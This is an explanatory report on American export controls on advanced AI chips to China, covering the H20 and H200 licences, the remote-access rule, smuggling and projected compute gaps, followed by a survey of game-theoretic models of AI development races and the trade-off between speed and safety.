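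Most of Nvidia's chips never pass through the United States, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also needs rules that cover foreign-made goods. Its foreign direct product rules apply American law to a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does, including TSMC's. The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* revised the foreign direct product rule for AI chips in January 2025. The bureau later scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the revised rule's worldwide reach.

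Finally, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the equipment for making advanced chips. If it banned only the chips, Chinese factories could buy the best machines and make the chips themselves. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make this equipment, followed with their own controls in 2023 under American pressure. In December 2024 the bureau restricted more equipment, set new rules for foreign-made tools, and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

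### From the first controls to the H20

The Biden administration introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

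The first version of the controls was seriously flawed because it required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed the connections between chips and sold China the A800 and later the H800, which could calculate as fast as the versions it sold elsewhere. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers made up for some of the lost speed by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

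In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by replacing the connection-speed test with the density test. DeepSeek trained V3 on a type of chip that Nvidia had legally sold in China for several months before the change. People often cite V3 as proof that export controls don't work, but it is better evidence that the 2022 threshold was in the wrong place.

By the end of 2024, officials were more worried about chips reaching Chinese developers through other countries. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how much compute they could import, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and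 trusted partner countries.

Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

In April 2025 the administration changed course on the H20, telling Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence because Chinese buyers might use it in supercomputers. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, wrote in The Cairo Review that officials saw the H20 as the last gap in the hardware controls. The chip is good at inference, which models need a great deal of when they reason at length or work as agents. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell.

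The administration reversed the ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which it denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

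### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, and that the government would take a 25 per cent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

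The bureau attached several conditions to protect the American lead in compute. An exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. Because the cap counts past shipments, it is less restrictive for a chip like the H200, which has been on sale since 2024. If Nvidia had already shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China.

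Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect its share as a 25 per cent import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government could not collect it as an export tax, which the American constitution forbids.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, about forty times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

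### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre because the chips never went to China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials had begun to study the practice by August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill against the practice in January.

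The Bureau of Industry and Security acted first, with an interim final rule in force since 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau argues that this compute could help the companies train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

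*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that compute counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so the rule would cover a training run of that size but not most small customers. A provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the bureau adds up the compute of data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips.

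Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau will review applications case by case, so it could still allow a lot of renting. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show people, because it doesn't consider them a comparable security threat.

The rule also tightens controls on who can have advanced chips made abroad. In 2024, researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although TSMC wasn't allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip needed a licence unless they could show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in China and some other countries fewer ways to overcome that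 presumption.

Its effects were visible within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report by the research company SemiAnalysis, cites Korean press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. But the report notes that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

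### Smuggling and weak enforcement

Export controls do little if people can smuggle the chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is enough power to run about a million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H200, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling. It would run fewer of the newer chips, which use more power each.

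Their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this difference need not be suspicious, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. A server that goes to Malaysia first therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

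Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips. The researchers trace at least $11 billion of trade in 2026 this way. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips. An average price doesn't show what is inside any particular server, and the 1.5-gigawatt figure rests partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. But the prices make it hard to believe that smugglers are moving only a few suitcases of chips.

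The Megaspeed case suggests officials sometimes failed to act even when they had a suspect. Megaspeed is a Singapore company the Commerce Department was investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the department paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the bureau. The department also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, after leaks had made the case a public scandal.

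Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December that the company had complied with export controls, Newsweek reported. He also said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News. A few days earlier, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

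### The case for denying chips

Supporters of tight controls care about chips mainly because of what AI developers can do with them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that critics misjudge the controls by treating them as semiconductor policy. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and some experts expect a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. On this view, controls limit China's supply while domestic US investment widens the gap in compute.

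China's own chip factories are the main threat to this plan, but supporters of controls think those factories are far behind. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. A Commerce Department official had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 in 2025. Even under the paper's assumption, Huawei would produce only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows much faster than Huawei's, which rises fivefold.

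American sales could change these proportions quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American advantage in compute would shrink to less than four times if Nvidia sold China the B30A, a less powerful version of its newer Blackwell chips. In the think tank's most aggressive scenario, other American companies would also sell comparable chips in large numbers, and China could end up with 1.1 times as much compute as the United States. A cap like the one on the H200 would rule out sales on that scale.

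Anthropic adds a safety argument. It wants developers to pace frontier AI, and believes the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. It also thinks recursive self-improvement may be months away, so any delay in tightening controls could waste the American lead in compute. Supporters of pacing therefore have a reason to deny chips to China even if they don't care which country's companies make more money.

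### The case for selling them

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks American companies should compete for Chinese customers. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. He regards recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, so he sees no brief window in which denying China chips would be decisive. He argues that over a longer period, selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips, give Nvidia more money for research and leave Huawei with fewer customers.

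The argument about dependence has a serious flaw, because Beijing doesn't want to depend on American chips. Its regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 just after Washington had allowed them. Chinese companies did spend $2.4 billion on licensed chips in a single quarter, so many of them would rather have Nvidia's products. But the Chinese government sees those purchases as a weakness and can limit them whenever domestic chips are good enough.

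Analysts disagree about how much blocking H200 sales to China helps Huawei. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told Tao that a long halt in shipments could push companies that had planned to use the H200 for inference to switch to domestic chips sooner. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would lose little business to Nvidia if the sales were allowed.

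Memory seems to be a large part of the problem. According to Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*, each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the supply of these stacks limits production more than the supply of processors does. Futurum still estimates that Huawei's chip output will grow about 14-fold in nine quarters and that output at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, will grow about 21-fold in eleven. It also puts CXMT only one product generation behind its South Korean rival SK Hynix. Extra demand for Huawei's chips can't relieve the current memory shortage, but it can give CXMT a reason to build another factory. Denying chips to China is therefore likely to reduce Chinese compute at first and to help Chinese suppliers more over time.

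The weakest argument for selling advanced chips to China is that Nvidia needs the revenue to fund its research. The company spent about $7.3 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $12.9 billion two years later, although the controls had tightened in between. China provided about 13 per cent of its revenue in the later year. More Chinese sales would raise revenue, but demand elsewhere has grown so much that Nvidia's research hasn't obviously suffered.

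### What the controls have cost

Smaller suppliers have fared differently. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere studied American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. After the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than their usual relationship to the market would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Bank lending to them, their profits and their employment also fell.

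The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls didn't cover, and the economists found no evidence that they made up for this by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries. The study covers export controls on many kinds of goods, so it can't isolate the effect of the AI chip rules. The fall in share prices reflects the losses investors expected, which may differ from the companies' eventual losses.

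Sales of chipmaking equipment to China, by contrast, rose for a while. SEMI, an industry association, counted almost $50 billion of equipment sales to China in 2024, more than to any other country. Chinese factories bought machines the controls didn't cover and stockpiled others in case Washington restricted them later. Foreign equipment makers earned well from these sales, but the machines also gave China much of the capacity its chip industry now relies on.

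The controls have both hindered Chinese companies and given them a reason to innovate. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Its work on the H800 shows how a shortage can push engineers to use chips more efficiently. In one of the few broad studies, Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field over the first two decades of the century. Where the two had separated more, Chinese companies produced more patents but were less productive and had lower market values. Most of the data comes from before the chip controls, and companies can file patents that are worth very little, so the study doesn't show that the controls have either crippled Chinese innovation or spurred it.

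In The Cairo Review, Triolo makes the broadest case against the controls. He puts the cost to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and argues that the damage to their research will grow over the next decade. He also thinks the policy's designers almost never consider the benefits of advanced AI to Chinese patients or to climate research. He says China's best models come from civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that no military user would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad.

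His most serious objection concerns Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI because of chips from TSMC's Taiwanese factories, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise have considered. He adds that the controls prevent the cooperation with China that any global safety regime would need.

Some of the claims Triolo made in 2025 have held up better than others. Anthropic has since reported that the Chinese armed forces are buying DeepSeek's models, which makes civilian and military AI look much less separate than he suggests. The two governments also agreed in 2026 to talk about superintelligence, so the controls haven't blocked all dialogue. But he was right to expect retaliation. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how Beijing's limits on rare earths turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have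 leverage. The title refers to Sullivan's promise to guard only a few technologies but guard them well. The Asia Society argues that the restrictions have since grown to cover whole supply chains, from AI to biotechnology and green technology.

China's Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint the day after the bureau announced its November 2026 rule. According to Tao, it said the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and disrupting the world's chip supply chains. The complaint has some force on remote access, where an American agency tells a Malaysian company which customers it may serve, but it is weaker as a general defence of free trade, since Beijing restricts its own rare earth exports for strategic reasons.

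### Where each policy could lead by 2030

Rhodium Group has tried to estimate how much difference the choice of policy would make, using the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress crack down on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The last column expresses the ratios as the units of compute Chinese companies would have for every 100 in the United States.

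| Policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030 per 100 American units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 times | 5 times | 20 |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 times | 3 times | 33 |
| Strict | Weak | 12 times | 17 times | 6 |
| Strict | Strong | 12 times | 5 times | 20 |

The gap in 2027 depends mostly on American policy. Strict enforcement widens it from 6 times to 12, because it cuts off rented, smuggled and licensed chips before China can replace them. By 2030 Chinese factories matter much more. Under strict enforcement, the gap that year ranges from 17 times to 5, depending on how those factories perform.

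The ratios exaggerate this difference. If American compute is the same in every version, strict enforcement removes about 14 units of Chinese compute when domestic production is weak and 13 when it is strong. Strong production adds about 14 units under strict enforcement and 13 under the transactional policy, so the two factors are about equally important in 2030. The ratio jumps to 17 only because China would have so little compute left that losing a few more units changes the ratio a lot.

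Huang is in effect arguing that the strength of Chinese production depends on how strictly Washington enforces the controls. If strict enforcement strengthens Chinese production and American sales would keep it weak, Washington is choosing between the first and last rows of the table, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold in both. Strict enforcement would then give the United States a larger advantage for a few years, but not in 2030. American companies would also lose sales, and China would probably retaliate to some extent.

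If Chinese production depends mainly on Beijing's decisions and on access to equipment and memory, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead whether production is weak or strong. The evidence favours this view, though not overwhelmingly. Beijing began its drive for self-reliance years before the chip controls and continued it when Washington offered the H20. But Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia leaves, and Rhodium's figures suggest that even a moderate boost to their production would cancel much of the gain from strict enforcement by 2030.

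The choice also depends on which year matters more. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement within a year or two will care most about 2027, when strict enforcement gives the United States a much larger lead regardless of how well Chinese factories perform. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, will care more about 2030 and afterwards, when the benefit of strict enforcement is less certain. The transactional policy also has an advantage that the ratios don't capture, because Washington could cut off rented chips in a crisis, although it couldn't take back the models that Chinese companies had already trained on them.

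Either policy requires Washington to first crack down on chip smuggling and unregulated renting, since Chinese companies have little reason to accept American terms if they can get the same chips another way. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep changing. China would then continue to build its own chip industry, while the United States would get neither the full revenue from selling chips nor the full lead in computing power from refusing to sell them.

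## How rivalry changes the choice between speed and safety

Supporters of chip controls argue that a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful. Critics reply that the rivalry itself uses up that time. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built simple mathematical models in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed. The models show what has to be true for a longer lead to make anyone safer, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

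### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI fails, the disaster harms every team equally.

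A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team has to go just below *s* − *D* to overtake it. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the trailing team. It holds back only if

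*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the trailing team could overtake it with a safety level of 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get by holding back. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

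Doubling the lead has the same effect in this model as halving the enmity. A policy can also change both. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. These numbers are invented, and nobody can put the measured lead of four to eight months into the formula, because *D* is in units of safety, not months. But anyone arguing for controls on safety grounds has to consider how Beijing will react as well as how far behind it will be.

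Competitors could also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the gains, since each has less reason to fear losing if the winner can't keep everything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk of disaster when teams know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. A higher maximum means that differences in capability matter more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these risks:

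| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, and it might take a risk when it would have won anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong.

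Adding teams usually raises the risk because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent risk in the first row rises to 67 per cent.

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A number called decisiveness measures how reliably the higher score wins. A team that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. Teams generally take fewer risks when luck matters more, because they gain less by cutting corners on safety.

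Luck can also reverse the finding about information. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because teams that discover a wide gap can relax and teams that discover a narrow one have less to gain by rushing.

It is hard to say which case applies to the United States and China. American government testers publish estimates of how far Chinese models lag, but developers in both countries keep unreleased models secret. If progress comes mainly from adding chips, a lead should be fairly decisive. If it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, luck matters more and publishing the size of the gap is less dangerous.

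Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans learned that their rival was ahead but within reach, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. But secrecy can also make a country overestimate its rival, as Americans did when they believed there was a missile gap with the Soviet Union. Albert Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, could hardly have built a bomb in response.

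### Why a laggard may take the bigger risk

In the simple two-team model, a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this is not always true when states learn over time and choose when to act. In each period of their model, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster.

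A laggard with little chance of winning waits, and the race is fairly safe. The race becomes dangerous when the laggard is capable enough to win by gambling, particularly if it would hate to lose. The paper compares this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If the laggard caught up, it would take less risk, because it could get the same performance from a technology it understood better.

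An experiment offers some support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. Volunteers in a game are not governments, but the result suggests that the tendency to take more risks when behind is not limited to mathematical models.

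This is awkward for advocates of chip controls, because a policy that keeps China slightly behind but still able to win could create this kind of laggard. However, the risk depends on Beijing caring enough about coming first to gamble, and the public evidence doesn't yet show that it does.

Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the states are level they use the safer version. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop holding back. Once both are using the most powerful version, any further safety improvement makes a disaster less likely. This is an argument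 for finishing safety work before announcing it, and perhaps for sharing large improvements more readily than small ones.

### When regulating a race helps

In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and co-authors asked when governments should make developers follow safety procedures. In their model, developers have to complete a series of steps, and each developer can follow the procedures or skip them. Skipping the procedures saves money and time but risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

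Suppose the race is short, the prize is large, and skipping safety procedures makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If skipping them carries less than a one-in-three chance of a setback, two developers who both skip them do better on average than two who both follow them. At exactly one in three, the two pairs do equally well, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If the chance is above about 78 per cent, careful developers do better than those who skip, and others copy them without any rule. Regulation helps between those two levels of risk, where developers would all be better off being careful but each is tempted to skip.

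Han and co-authors find that regulation can do harm if it applies to every kind of AI. But their calculation includes only developers' gains and losses. Counting harm to the public would make regulation worthwhile in more cases.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up, includes the chance that customers discover unsafe practices and refuse the product. If two developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, skipping safety procedures raises one developer's share from 50 to 60 per cent. A 17 per cent chance of discovery cancels this gain, but not the money saved on safety. The risk of discovery could restrain a company selling software, but would do little to restrain a government that expected lasting dominance.

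### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If racing alone brings less benefit, the race can become an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side races only if it expects the other to. An agreement not to race then mainly has to convince each side that the other is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to punish cheating.

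Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show how one game turns into the other. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but imposes a cost on both. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating one. One country can then expect the following:

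| Its choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |

If the shared loss is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 3, a country does better by being careful when its rival is careful and accelerating when its rival accelerates, so it is an assurance game. The game changes at a loss of 2, which equals the expected gain from accelerating alone, because doing so raises the chance of first place by 25 percentage points and first place is worth 8 more than second.

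In the assurance game above, a country should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be. Its view of the rival also affects how bad it thinks second place would be. An American official who expects a victorious China to dominate the United States might value second place at −10. Accelerating alone would then gain 5, more than the shared loss of 3, and the official would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

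Each government also has to guess the other's preferences. If Washington prefers mutual restraint but thinks Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma, it should expect Beijing to accelerate and should accelerate too, even if Beijing would also rather be careful.

Stopping altogether changes the calculation, because then nobody comes second. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, compares building superintelligence with a pause by both sides. If winning is worth *W* and a disaster would cost *L*, a mutual pause is better than building alone when the chance of disaster is above

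*W* / (*W* + *L*)

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent risk of disaster is enough to justify a mutual pause. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, since nobody loses during a mutual pause. Katzke and Futerman also consider the race a trust dilemma, and Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

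The forum post quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who thinks the chance of disaster would have to be well above 50 per cent for deterrence to work. Ash argues that making superintelligence and using it are the same action, so a country that had paused couldn't retaliate against one that built it in secret. A nuclear power, by contrast, can still strike back. Being unable to retaliate makes trusting the wrong rival much more dangerous, though it doesn't change the threshold for preferring a mutual pause.

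### Unequal rivals and late decisions

A lead can make a pause harder to agree on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state racing to superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Its formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays little part. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

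If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, two equal states could agree to pause. But if one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both race or both pause, it will pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The rival will race, because that is its only realistic chance of winning. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, the problem is a laggard that still has some hope of winning.

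More uncertainty about who would win makes pausing easier. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, the two thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The algebra doesn't depend on that position, but anyone who uses it has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, and people who disagree about this can reach opposite conclusions.

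*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion because its model starts later, when both sides are ready to deploy AGI. In an example with a prize of 100, a 50 per cent chance that the AI is safe, a disaster that would cost each side 200, and development costs of 10, deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. Deploying first is therefore better by 40, and the gap would be the same if the disaster cost 2,000.

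The disaster doesn't affect the choice because Tan compares only going first with going second. Both countries would avoid the disaster if neither deployed, but a country that is certain its rival is about to deploy can't choose that outcome. Tan's result is therefore what happens in an assurance game once trust is gone. Abraham and colleagues study the decision before the race is under way, when a larger danger can still persuade both sides to hold back.

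Tan also explains why worrying about safety can speed up a race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. By its own estimate, going first lowers the risk of disaster from 50 to 40 per cent. Its rival may likewise believe that its own AI is safer, in which case the developers most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

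A second version of Abraham and colleagues' model also includes the returns countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. In the earlier example, with a shared cost of 1 and each country keeping to one strategy, the stability of mutual care depends on how likely AGI is in each period. If the chance is 10 per cent, mutual care is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.11 more per period than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 1 more. Governments would therefore find restraint easier while they still think AGI is some way off.

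### How well the assumptions hold

These models assume that safety work slows developers down, which is only partly true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI system's answers and developers train it to give better ones. Researchers developed the method partly as safety work, but it also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Carelessness can also make a company fall behind its rivals. In October 2023, a robotaxi made by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

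Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that accidents of this kind could cause a backlash and reduce the advantage of moving fast. But some precautions take time, such as testing a finished model for another month. If the first 0.3 of safety did not slow teams down in the two-team model, no team would choose less than 0.3, but the same trade-off would apply above that level.

Assuming that the race ends when one country wins can overstate or understate the danger. A country that can catch up later has less reason to fear losing, which lowers enmity and makes the race safer. But it may also build its own dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk as much as the winner's. If enmity is at its highest and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's precautions count, unless the race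 is mild enough that both choose complete safety anyway. They choose less because each side's caution slows only that side, while its rival shares the benefit.

The choice also depends on whether a disaster would hit everyone. A superintelligence beyond human control would threaten both countries, but a faulty product might ruin only the company that sold it. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader's failure left the trailing team unharmed and with half the prize, the trailing team would have more reason to wait, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7. Stafford and colleagues find that rivals can still take too many risks when each is harmed only by its own disasters, but neither then has to deploy early to stop the other from causing one.

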